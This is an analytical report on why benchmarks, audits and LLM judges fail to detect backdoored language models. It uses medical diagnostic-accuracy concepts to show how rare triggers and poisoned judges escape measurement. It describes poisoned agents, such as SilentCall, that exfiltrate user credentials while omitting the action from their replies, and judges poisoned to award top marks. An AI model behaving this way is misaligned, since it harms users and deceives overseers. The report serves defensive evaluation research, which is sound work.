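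Some backdoors leave accuracy the same with the trigger as without it. The SilentCall agents did the requested work but also uploaded the user's credentials, so a test that scored only the work would give the same result even if every question contained the trigger.

### Which triggers a benchmark could contain

*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors in language models, divides triggers into explicit ones, such as particular characters or sentences, and implicit ones, such as a writing style. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) classifies them more finely, including ordinary meanings, combinations of several triggers and conditions that build up over time. An evaluator mainly needs to know how often a trigger would appear in a test not designed to contain it.

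| Trigger | Example | Could an ordinary medical benchmark contain it by chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | A random string of letters | Practically never |
| Date | A system date in a certain year | In every question or in none |
| Paraphrase | A biblical style, or a certain sentence structure | Almost never for an odd style, often for a common structure |
| Named entity | A drug's brand name | Possibly, but in very few questions |
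| Topic | Fever | Very likely |
| Context | Earlier messages in a conversation | Not if each question stands alone |

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes experiments with two fixed triggers that no exam would contain, the made-up word "BadMagic" and a random string of 27 letters. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* that such strings make good triggers because language models have hardly ever seen them, so training can attach a new behaviour to them without interference from what the model already knows. Their rarity also keeps them out of benchmarks. Very short tokens may be an exception. Xie and colleagues mention an attack on a model for predicting deaths in hospital that used triggers such as "mn" and "cf". Doctors commonly write CF for cystic fibrosis, so a test question could contain that trigger.

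**Dates.** According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, MedMCQA consists of Indian entrance exam questions from 1991 to 2022 and questions from mock tests. An exam question from 2022 is unlikely to mention 2026. But if the testing software gives the model today's date with each question, a trigger on the current year affects the whole benchmark. If the software gives no date, or if the trigger is a future date, the benchmark contains no triggered questions.

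The experiments in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used two sentence structures and the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare as triggers. No exam writer would choose those styles, but medical exams are full of sentences with one of the structures, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause, as in "If the fever returns, the patient needs a blood test." A model that reacted to every such sentence would do visibly badly on ordinary tests, though it might react only when the whole prompt has that form. The trigger in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) is an emotional way of writing, with no fixed phrase. Exam questions are rarely emotional, but a chatbot for patients would receive frightened or angry messages every day.

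**Named entities.** In a sample that *MedMCQA* (2022) sorted by hand, 22.49% of the answers were drug names. A general exam is still unlikely to include any one rare brand, but some benchmarks cover drugs systematically. *FDARxBench* (2026) fills drug names into templates that ask, for example, about the recommended dosage. RxQA, a question set from *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), draws on the labels of 800 drugs from a US database and 1,748 from a British one. The hospital's brand could well be among them, although a question that used only the generic name would not trigger the backdoor. But if every label had the same number of questions, each label would account for about 0.04% of the total, which is close to the brand's share of the hospital's notes, so the overall score would not reveal the backdoor even if the benchmark contained the trigger.

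*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examines triggers that depend on meaning, where any question related to the attacker's chosen topic produces the planted behaviour. A benchmark is more likely to include a broad topic than any other kind of trigger. For instance, the Chinese word for fever appears in 5.3% of the MedQA test questions that Xie and colleagues used.

An attacker can make a trigger much rarer by requiring several words to appear together. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) uses a trigger of one to five ordinary terms from the user's field, which can appear anywhere in a request. If each of three terms appeared independently in 5% of notes, all three would appear together in only 1 in 8,000. Related terms would appear together more often, so an attacker can largely control how often the trigger occurs by choosing the words.

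Some triggers depend on a question's context, such as the environment in which an agent works or what the user said earlier. A benchmark of separate questions can't include a trigger that builds up over several messages, no matter which subjects the questions cover.

### Exam format and exam setting

Even a benchmark question on the right subject can differ greatly from the hospital model's daily work of reading notes and writing down doses. *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023) quotes a MedQA question that describes an unconscious 18-year-old who smells of alcohol, gives some of his test results, and asks which chemical reaction his liver cells will favour. The model picks one of four options, such as "Pyruvate to acetyl-CoA". The options in MedMCQA are 2.69 tokens long on average. When Xie and colleagues tested their models, they counted only the first letter of the output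 as the answer.

Multiple-choice tests limit how a planted behaviour can appear. Suppose the trigger makes the model recommend ten times the correct dose. If that dose is not among the four options, the model has to choose another one, and by guessing it would be right a quarter of the time. If triggered questions made up 5% of the test, measured accuracy would fall by 0.05 × (85 − 25), or 3 points, instead of the 4.25 points lost if every triggered answer were wrong.

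The trigger can also include the input's format. If a backdoor works only on inputs without answer options, no multiple-choice question can reveal it, even one that names the drug in the trigger. The trigger could also depend on the setting. Exam questions are tidy and self-contained, while real notes have record numbers, abbreviations and the hospital's own headings. If those headings were the trigger, it would appear in every real note and in no public benchmark. The benchmark score would then overstate the model's accuracy in use by 85 points, compared with 0.04 points for the rare brand.

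The pharmacists would soon notice a model that always recommended dangerous doses. They might take much longer to notice a subtler behaviour, such as a slight preference for one manufacturer's drugs. The medical experiments described so far did not test triggers of this kind, so it is not known how reliably a model would learn them.

### Averages that hide a failing group

Xie and colleagues measured how much of the damage to a model's accuracy on one subject shows in a general score. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 1,300 correctly answered questions that did not mention fever and 125 questions about fever with wrong answers. Each wrong answer came with a short explanation supporting it, such as an argument that typhoid typically causes a fluctuating fever, when the correct answer was a continuous one. The attack used no trigger. The wrong answers lowered accuracy on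 fever questions only when they came with explanations.

The team also fine-tuned the model on the 1,300 correct examples alone, which provides a clean control.

| Model | Fever questions (183) | Other questions (3,243) | All questions (3,426) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 79.8% | 82.1% | 82.0% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 79.2% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| After poisoned fine-tuning | 71.6% | 78.9% | 78.5% |

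The poisoned model scored 7.6 points lower than the clean control on fever questions and 2.5 points lower overall. Because fever questions make up 5.3% of the test, they account for 0.4 of those 2.5 points, and the rest comes from lower scores on other subjects. If the poison had affected only fever questions, the overall score would have fallen from 81.0% to 80.6%, a drop too small to raise suspicion.

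The concentrated effect on fever is less certain than it looks in the table. With 183 questions, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points. When the team doubled the number of poisoned examples to 250, the loss was no longer concentrated on fever. Accuracy was 6.6 points below the original model's on fever questions and 7.9 points below on the others. A second experiment, which targeted inflammation, is better evidence that the damage concentrates on the targeted topic. In it, 250 poisoned examples lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on the 577 questions about inflammation and by 3.5 points on the rest.

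*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps between an average and its worst part. It studies backdoored image classifiers after a defender has altered their weights to remove the backdoor, so the losses it reports are side effects of the repair, not of the poison. The table shows three of its results, each from a different repair method. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard sets of small images.

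| Picture set | Classes | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Change in the worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −2.05 | −13.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −1.91 | −52.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | +0.72 | −25.00 |

Song and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to dilution. When all classes have equally many test pictures, a loss in one class lowers the overall accuracy by that loss divided by the number of classes. This is the visible-loss formula with q equal to 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so the 52-point loss took only 0.52 points off the overall score. The last row shows that gains in some classes can more than make up for losses in others. With only 100 test pictures per class, the worst of 100 classes will always look bad partly by chance, but chance doesn't explain a loss of 52 points.

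Gains on some questions could hide losses on others in specialist models too, because fine-tuning usually aims to raise accuracy across a whole field. A buyer who sees a medical model's average accuracy rise by three points may not check whether its answers about some drugs got worse.

Breaking the results down by class or subject would have exposed all of these failures. This is possible because someone can name the groups beforehand. Every picture has a class label, and a computer can search for the word "fever". Guessing which group to check is less reliable. Song and colleagues found that in 36 of 48 combinations of picture set, attack and repair method, the class that the attacker had targeted was never the worst affected. The hospital could break down its model's results by age, ward and illness without ever grouping the notes that name this brand, and even if it did sort by brand,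 that group would usually be empty.

### When an adversary chooses the missing cases

Medical studies usually leave out cases by accident or for convenience. Researchers recruit in hospitals because patients are easy to find there, so they miss people with mild symptoms who stay at home. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the cases on which the model fails, and can read the public benchmarks first to pick cases they don't include.

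The direction of the error is more predictable with a backdoored model. An attacker wants the model to look good, so the cases missing from the test questions are ones on which it does worse, and the measured accuracy is too high. In Elie and Coste's study, the smear test had a higher sensitivity but a lower specificity in referral clinics than in screening, so data from the wrong setting would have overstated one and understated the other.

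A backdoor is also harder to detect from nearby cases than a weakness in a medical test. The dipstick missed more infections in patients with fewer symptoms, so a study of moderately ill patients would have shown signs of the problem. A backdoored model's performance may not decline gradually like this. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when the input contained a similar but different trigger. Likewise, the medication model's good answers about one brand don't show that it will answer well about the next.

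The standard remedy for spectrum bias is representative sampling. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate a test on the population in which doctors will use it. Pavlou and colleagues describe one practical method, consecutive sampling, in which researchers enrol every eligible patient over a set period and so can't pick the easy ones. They cite an analysis in which studies without consecutive sampling overestimated diagnostic accuracy by about 50%.

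The hospital can get much of the same benefit by testing its model on every note from a few ordinary weeks. Real notes have the right format and headings, so the sample would contain any trigger that depends on them. It would also include common topics about as often as they occur in practice, and an attacker from outside the hospital could not have read the notes beforehand. The score is a fair estimate of how often the model gives wrong answers in current use.

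A fair estimate of average accuracy still gives each note the same weight, whether a mistake would be harmless or fatal. It also can't rule out a rare trigger. More fundamentally, representative sampling assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and an attacker can break that assumption after the test. A trigger made of random letters won't appear in the hospital's records until someone types it into a note. This year's notes also won't contain a trigger that depends on next year's date. In both cases, the hospital could test the model on every note it has stored and still miss the backdoor.

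Representative sampling is also difficult in medicine when a condition is rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues report in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), a collection of conference abstracts, that they had to use a case-control design to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school because hearing loss was so uncommon. They recruited affected and unaffected children separately, despite the known risk of spectrum bias. A hospital could similarly add notes with suspected triggers to its test set. But Hyde and colleagues knew which condition they were looking for and could find children who had it, while the hospital would have to guess which of thousands of brand names, dates and phrases to include.

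## Which of the model's outputs does anyone check?

Even if a note that names the brand reaches the medication model, the hospital learns of the dangerous dose only if someone compares it with the right one. A benchmark compares every answer with an answer key. In daily use, pharmacists mostly check answers that look suspicious, and hardly anyone checks the rest. Medical researchers also have difficulty checking every result when a reference standard is expensive, painful or risky, and they call the resulting error verification bias.

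### Partial and differential verification

Partial verification bias arises when researchers apply the reference standard mainly to patients who tested positive and leave unchecked patients out of the analysis. Patients whose disease the test missed are among those who tested negative, so most of them are left out and sensitivity looks too high. Specificity looks too low because most of the healthy patients who tested negative are left out too.

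The effect can be very large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) discusses a study in which 14,273 people had a heart scan but only 1,853 had the reference standard, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Pavlou and colleagues report that the scan's uncorrected sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 13%. After a statistical correction, the figures were 65% and 67%.

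Differential verification bias arises when researchers also check the patients who tested negative, but against a different and usually weaker reference standard. Both problems arose in PIOPED, an American study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in an artery of the lung). According to *Value of the ventilation/perfusion scan in acute pulmonary embolism* (1990), 931 patients had the scan, and 755 of them also had the reference test, angiography (an X-ray of the lung's arteries). Angiography was less common after a reassuring scan, and only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had it. The investigators instead followed the other 74 for a year and found no sign of a clot.

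The negative predictive value of such a scan is 91% (52 of 57) if the analysis leaves out those 74 patients, and 96% (126 of 131) if it counts them all as free of clots. The 91% is probably too low, because doctors are more willing to do an invasive test on patients who seem ill for other reasons. The 96% may be too high, because a small clot can dissolve unnoticed. The investigators thought the true value lay in between, possibly closer to 96%.

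Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, show how much a weaker standard can inflate a test's measured accuracy. They use the example of an ultrasound test for intussusception, in which part of a child's bowel slides into the next part. Children with a positive ultrasound had a contrast enema, which shows the condition reliably. The study counted 104 children as correctly cleared, but doctors had checked 86 of them only by observation, without an enema. The condition sometimes corrects itself. If 9 of those 86 children had it and recovered, the ultrasound's sensitivity would be 76%, not the published 93%. The ultrasound appears correct for such a child whatever its result, because the enema confirms a positive result and recovery seems to confirm a negative one.

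Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and found that differential verification inflated the diagnostic odds ratio by a factor of 2.2 on average, while partial verification left it unchanged. Pavlou and colleagues point out that the result for partial verification may be misleading, because an increase in sensitivity and a decrease in specificity can cancel out in the ratio. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

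### Correcting for the unchecked cases

For a model in daily use, each output is a case. The index test is whatever flags an output, such as an automatic filter or a nurse's complaint, and the target condition is harm. Suppose the hospital's model has produced 10,000 outputs and a filter has flagged 500. The pharmacists check all 500 and a random 95 of the other 9,500.

| | Checked: harmful | Checked: harmless | Not checked | Total |
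|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 94 | 9,405 | 9,500 |

If the pharmacists count only the checked outputs, the filter's sensitivity is 100 ÷ 101, or 99%, and its specificity is 94 ÷ 494, or 19%. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the share of harmful outputs among those checked in each row and applies it to the whole row. Let N₊ and N₋ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs, and p₊ and p₋ the shares of checked outputs in each group that prove harmful. Then:

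corrected sensitivity = N₊p₊ ÷ (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

corrected specificity = N₋(1 − p₋) ÷ [N₊(1 − p₊) + N₋(1 − p₋)]

Here N₊p₊ is 500 × 0.2, or 100. One harmful output among the 95 unflagged outputs checked implies about 9,500 ÷ 95, or 100, among all unflagged outputs. The corrected sensitivity is 100 ÷ 200, or 50%, and the corrected specificity is 9,400 ÷ 9,800, or 96%. The filter misses half of the harmful outputs but raises few false alarms, the opposite of what the uncorrected figures suggest.

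The correction assumes that the decision to check an output depended only on whether the filter had flagged it. Within each row, the checked outputs must be representative of the unchecked ones. Statisticians call the unchecked results "missing at random" when the decision not to check them depended only on recorded information. The assumption holds here because the pharmacists chose the 95 outputs at random.

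Even so, the estimate is very imprecise, because the 100 missed outputs are extrapolated from one harmful output in the sample. If the pharmacists had found none, the corrected sensitivity would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 33%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 98%. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case among the women checked would have reduced it to 70%. In their simulations, a study that checked a tenth of its 5,000 people measured a test's overall accuracy about as precisely as a study that checked all of its 100 people.

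### When harmful outputs look normal

Now suppose the hospital has the poisoned model. The brand appears in 1 in 2,000 notes, so about 5 of the 10,000 outputs contain a dangerous dose because of the trigger. If the filter flags none of them, each has a 1 in 100 chance of being among the 95 that the pharmacists check. Even though the sampling is fair, the pharmacists have only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99⁵) of finding at least one.

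The filter's overall sensitivity would hardly reveal it either. If the filter caught 100 of 200 other harmful outputs and none of the 5 triggered ones, its sensitivity would fall only from 50% to 49%.

The problem is worse if the pharmacists choose which unflagged outputs to check. In medicine, doctors usually choose to test people who are likely to be ill. Newman and Kohn describe newborns who don't look very jaundiced but get a blood test because the doctor knows of another risk factor. These babies are more likely than the untested ones to have a problem, so the examination looks less reliable at ruling it out than it is. A backdoor can reverse this bias if the doses it produces look plausible to someone who doesn't look them up, because the pharmacists will pass over them and check answers that are oddly worded or unusually long. The correction then treats the triggered outputs as though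 they resembled the checked ones.

More elaborate corrections use everything the researchers know about each patient. In multiple imputation, a computer fills in several plausible results for each unchecked patient, based on similar patients who were checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) recommends correction methods of this kind even when few results are missing. But the model can give a safe dose for one note and a dangerous dose for another that matches it in the patient's age, ward and illness, because only the second note uses the brand name. The computer will treat the two answers as equally safe unless the analyst has included the brand name as a variable, which an analyst would know to do only if they already suspected the trigger.

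de Groot and colleagues add that nobody can test the assumption behind these corrections with the data at hand, because the relevant information is exactly what is missing. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, likewise conclude that researchers can't deduce from the data why results are missing. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, lists 48 methods for imputing or correcting unchecked results, and some of them do allow for reasons that nobody recorded. Such a method still needs an assumption about those reasons. For a hidden backdoor, the hospital would have to guess how many triggered outputs it had overlooked, which is what it wanted to find out.

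### The parts of an output that a score ignores

A benchmark scores the model's output on every question, but often only part of that output. Some multiple-choice tests, like the one Xie and colleagues used, count only the letter, so a correct letter earns the point whatever explanation follows. In a clinic, the explanation matters too, because it might tell the patient to stop taking another drug.

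Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code and compare the result with the expected one. A program that sorts a list correctly and also copies a password file to another computer passes such a test. Agent benchmarks typically score whether the agent did what the user asked, and extra actions don't necessarily lower the score.

A human reader might notice a suspicious line of code, but people review less of the code that AI writes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) made by AI agents in popular repositories. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had reviews only from other agents. A person left a recorded review on about 16% of the total, though some maintainers may have read changes without commenting.

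*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source projects for AI research. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the median gap in review rate between these and AI-written ones was 8 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. For the contributors who relied most on automation, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

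*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one company that had told its developers to double their output with AI, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive human reviews fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, which suggests that the lighter reviews did not let in more ordinary defects.

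This is good evidence about bugs but weaker evidence about backdoors, because of differential verification. Reviewers read some changes, and the company judges the others by whether they later cause trouble. Code that secretly copies data may never cause trouble that a developer would notice, just as a blood clot may dissolve before anyone looks for it.

### SilentCall

The date-triggered agents of Pallakonda and colleagues exploit the gap between what an agent does and what people check. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a command, send an email or change a file. In 95% to 97% of the cases where the poisoned agents made the call that uploaded the user's credentials, they also made the call the user needed.

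The poisoned models had learned to leave the upload out of their replies. This took no special training, because the replies in the poisoned examples never mentioned it. When the team placed the same call and its result in a conversation with the unmodified base model, that model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its responses.

Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to approve each tool call at first, then switch to automatic approval after many correct results and read only the agent's summary. Users would then be relying on the model's own account of what it did to check its work.

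The team tested whether four safety and factuality benchmarks would reveal the poisoning. The table gives scores in percent, with the matched clean control first and the poisoned model second.

| Benchmark | Subject | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Popular falsehoods | 52.0 → 48.5 | 55.3 → 55.6 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers | 76.6 → 75.0 | 92.3 → 84.6 |
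| XSTest | Needless refusals | 79.7 → 82.7 | 84.0 → 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.7 → 25.5 | 35.4 → 33.0 |

Only the 7.7-point drop on BBQ in the larger model stands out. The team trained two further versions of that model with additional rewards, and both also scored at least 6 points below the control. But both started from the same poisoned model, so they are not independent evidence. The team also had only one clean control of each size, and clean fine-tuning alone had lowered the smaller model's BBQ score by 11 points. The poisoned models did better than their controls on XSTest. The larger model also did not show the TruthfulQA shifts that Hughes and colleagues found with other backdoors.

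Checking the calls themselves worked much better. The team built a monitor that examines each call before it runs. A small classifier first labels the call safe, warning or critical, then passes critical calls to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The team tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were malicious.

| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Average delay per call |
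|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

The smallest judge let through two malicious calls that the classifier had caught. In both cases the user had been asking about cloud storage credentials, so the upload looked relevant.

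The classifier had not seen the malicious command in training, which makes its result more impressive. However, all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, so the 100% measures how consistently the monitor recognises one attack in different conversations, not how many kinds of attack it would catch. Nearly a third of the calls in the test were malicious, far more than anyone would expect in practice. If 1 call in 10,000 were malicious, the monitor with the 2B judge would raise about 173 false alarms for every true one.

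A second detector needs the model's weights but not the trigger. The team raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, and gave the models ordinary requests with dates before 2026. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests. The clean controls never made it in 12,000 attempts across the two highest temperatures. A threshold of 0.5% separated all six poisoned models from the two controls. However, the team recognised the call by searching for its known text, so a tester who didn't know the planted behaviour would need another way to spot it. A third detector, which compared models' weights with those of a matched clean control, also separated the two groups, but its false-alarm rate is unknown because there was only one control of each size.

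### Models that nobody examines

Verification bias also affects what people know about poisoned models in general. Few users closely examine a model that seems to work. If experts do so only after a model has behaved strangely, nearly all known poisoned models will be ones that behaved strangely.

Newman and Kohn describe a medical study with the same flaw. The study determined who had appendicitis by examining the removed appendix under a microscope, so it included only children who had had surgery. Pain in the lower right of the abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%, because surgeons had rarely operated on children without that pain.

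The 161 training runs by Pallakonda and colleagues give an idea of how large the effect could be for backdoors. The backdoor took hold in 63 runs. In 25 of these, the model also made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, usually because the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones. If people investigated only models that misfired this often, they would find those 25 backdoors and miss the other 38. Judging from the backdoors they found, strange behaviour would seem to expose every backdoor, when it exposed only about 40%. The exact share depends on which mixtures of poisoned and clean examples the team chose, but an attacker has good reason to choose a mixture that rarely causes misfires.

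A long record of good service has the same weakness as the one-year follow-up in PIOPED. If a date triggers the backdoor, years of use before that date cannot reveal it. Later years may not reveal it either if the planted behaviour leaves no visible damage.

### What better checking costs

Cronin and Vickers suggest giving the reference standard to a random sample of people who tested negative, but warn that this puts people with no sign of disease through unnecessary procedures. A hospital can audit its model's unflagged outputs without hurting anyone, so the main burden is staff time. If each check takes three minutes, a random audit of 95 outputs takes under five hours, which makes it a practical way to estimate common harms. Looking for a rare trigger takes much longer. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 5 triggered outputs, the pharmacists would need to check about 4,280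 of the 9,500 unflagged ones, which would take 214 hours.

The pharmacists should examine every sampled output the same way, whether or not the filter flagged it. Ideally, they shouldn't know which ones were flagged, because Pavlou and colleagues note that a positive index test can lead people to search harder for evidence of disease. This takes a lot of work, most of it spent on harmless outputs. Where a single standard is impractical, de Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each standard. They describe a study of an arm-straightening test for elbow fractures, in which doctors planned to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone those who passed. Contrary to the plan, they also X-rayed 181 patients who had passed. Correcting the results using those X-rays lowered the test's negative predictive value below the 97% that the researchers wanted.

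For agents, the most useful change is to log every action, including those that the agent's reply leaves out. A checker can then record harms that the reply hides. Once someone discovers a trigger, a hospital or company can also search past activity for it, even if nobody noticed the harm at the time. Checking each call as it happens adds about half a second on average with the 2B judge, and someone has to deal with the legitimate calls that the check blocks. Logs can also contain patient details and passwords, which the organisation has to protect.

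Logging actions helps little with the medication model, which only writes doses. The hospital can store every dose and search for the brand later, but until someone has a reason to search, the hospital relies on pharmacists to compare the doses with the correct ones.

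## What happens when the answer key or the judge is wrong?

A pharmacist who checks a dose needs a correct one to compare it with, which may come from an answer key, an expert, a drug database or another language model acting as a judge. Any of these can be wrong, and the damage depends largely on whether the reference is wrong on the same cases as the model being tested. An attacker who plants a backdoor may be able to make these errors coincide.

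### Errors that fall at random

Pavlou and colleagues give an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers compared chest scans with a laboratory test for the virus. They put the scans' sensitivity at 97% and their specificity at 25%. But the laboratory test can miss early infections, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been correct. The researchers acknowledged that the true specificity might be higher and the true sensitivity lower.

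Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for the size of this distortion. They assume that the test and the reference err independently: among the true cases, the reference is no more likely to miss one that the test also missed, and likewise among the non-cases. Let P be the share of cases with the target condition, Se and Sp the index test's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_R and Sp_R those of the reference. Then:

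apparent sensitivity = [P × Se × Se_R + (1 − P)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_R)] ÷ [P × Se_R + (1 − P)(1 − Sp_R)]

The denominator is the share of cases that the reference labels positive, correctly or not. The numerator is the share that both the reference and the index test label positive.

In the hospital example, the filter flags 100 of the 200 harmful outputs and 400 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so its true sensitivity is 50%. If the hospital evaluates the filter with a judge that correctly labels 90% of harmful outputs and 98% of harmless ones, the judge will label 376 outputs harmful, 180 correctly and 196 incorrectly. The filter has flagged half of the 180 and about 4% of the 196, or 98 outputs in total. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 98 ÷ 376, or 26%.

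This judge labels nearly 98% of all outputs correctly, yet it makes the filter look half as good as it is. Harmful outputs are so rare that the 2% of harmless outputs the judge wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of harmful outputs it catches.

A researcher who knows the reference's accuracy can correct the results for its errors. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a study comparing a cell test for precancerous changes with an imperfect biopsy. One such correction raised the cell test's sensitivity from 65% to 89%. In their simulations, however, the method could return impossible values when fewer than 10% of people had the condition. Fewer than 10% of the hospital's outputs would be harmful, so it could face the same problem. If it believed that its judge cleared 96% of harmless outputs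 instead of 98%, the correction would give an estimate of minus 28 harmful outputs.

Answer keys have random errors too. If 5% of the entries in the pharmacists' key were wrong, the medication model would lose up to 4.25 points for correct answers that didn't match, about 100 times the 0.04 points that the backdoor takes off its score on ordinary notes. Such errors affect the clean and poisoned versions alike, so they mostly make the difference between the two harder to detect.

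### Errors that fall on the same cases

When a test and the reference it is judged against share errors, the test can look better than it is. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* contains a constructed example, which is easiest to follow with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have typhoid. The reference test detects only 100 of the 200 and gives no false positives. The index test detects 160 of the 200, so its true sensitivity is 80%.

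If the two tests err independently, the index test finds 80 of the 100 patients the reference test finds, so its apparent sensitivity matches its true sensitivity of 80%. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the index test finds 96 of those 100 patients and 64 of the 100 that the reference misses. Its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%, although it still finds 160 of all 200 patients.

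Suppose the hospital's 1,000-note test of the medication model somehow includes 50 notes that name the brand. The table compares three ways of marking the answers. The judge in the last row was poisoned in the same way as the model, so for this brand it marks the dangerous dose as right and every other dose as wrong.

| Marked by | Clean version's score | Poisoned version's score |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer key | 85.0% | 80.75% |
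| A judge that is wrong about a random 5% of answers | 81.5% | 77.7% |
| A judge with the same poison | 80.75% | 85.75% |

Random errors narrow the gap between the clean and poisoned models from 4.25 points to 3.8, and the clean model still scores higher. The poisoned judge makes about as many errors but puts the poisoned model ahead. With the earlier pass mark of 83.1%, the hospital would then reject the clean model and buy the poisoned one, even though its test contained plenty of triggered notes.

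A judge could acquire the same poison as the model it marks. Developers often build a judge by fine-tuning a general model, and the hospital's judge may share a downloaded base with its model. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive several rounds of clean training, so one poisoned base might compromise both the model and the judge. Two models with different bases can also learn the same falsehood from the same web pages. This seems more likely for topic-wide misinformation, such as the vaccine claims in Alber and colleagues' experiment, than for a secret trigger.

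### When the test helps to mark itself

Incorporation bias arises when the result of the test being evaluated forms part of the reference standard. It makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for blocked shunts, which are tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, which they made after looking at the scans. Pavlou and colleagues consider this reasonable because no independent standard existed, but the scans still influenced the standard used to judge them.

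Voting can have the same effect. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared a new test for respiratory viruses with an established one and used a third method to retest the samples on which the two disagreed. It counted a virus as present if two of the three methods detected it, then measured the new test against that consensus, which the new test's own results had helped determine.

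Evaluators of language models can easily do something similar. A hospital might save time by letting the medication model draft the answer key and asking pharmacists to correct it. A pharmacist who sees a plausible dose already filled in may not look it up. The bias also enters when three models decide the right answer by majority vote and one of them is the suspect model or another fine-tuned version of it. It enters more subtly when a judge reads the model's explanation along with the dose, because a persuasive argument for a wrong dose then counts as evidence that the dose is right.

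### Backdoors planted in judges

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *BadJudge* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in the judge. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to mark answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training examples so that it would associate a trigger with the top mark. They also trained a second model, the candidate, to put the trigger in every answer. The candidate then answered 80 standard questions, and the poisoned judge marked the answers.

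The team varied how much of the judge's training data the attacker controlled. The table gives the results for the trigger "cf", a rare word.

| Attacker's control over the poisoned examples | Mean mark, clean models | Mean mark, poisoned models | Answers given the top mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Text and marks | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, marks and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

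An attacker with full control needed to poison far less than 10% of the examples. When the team poisoned 1%, the judge still gave the top mark 81.2% of the time.

An ordinary check of the judge would not have revealed the rare-word trigger. Tong and colleagues measured how often the judge gave a clean candidate's answers exactly the same mark as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did. Agreement was 42.5% before the poisoning and 45% after it with full control. With so few questions, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so the change means little. A trigger based on sentence structure was easier to notice, because agreement fell to 25%. Even before the poisoning, the two judges gave different marks more often than not, which is itself a reason for caution.

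The team also poisoned a small guard model, which labels requests as safe or unsafe. On the attacker's inputs, the share of unsafe requests it labelled safe rose from 45% to 83%. Its accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 92.7%, so a developer who used it as the reference standard for a harm filter would have had no reason to doubt it.

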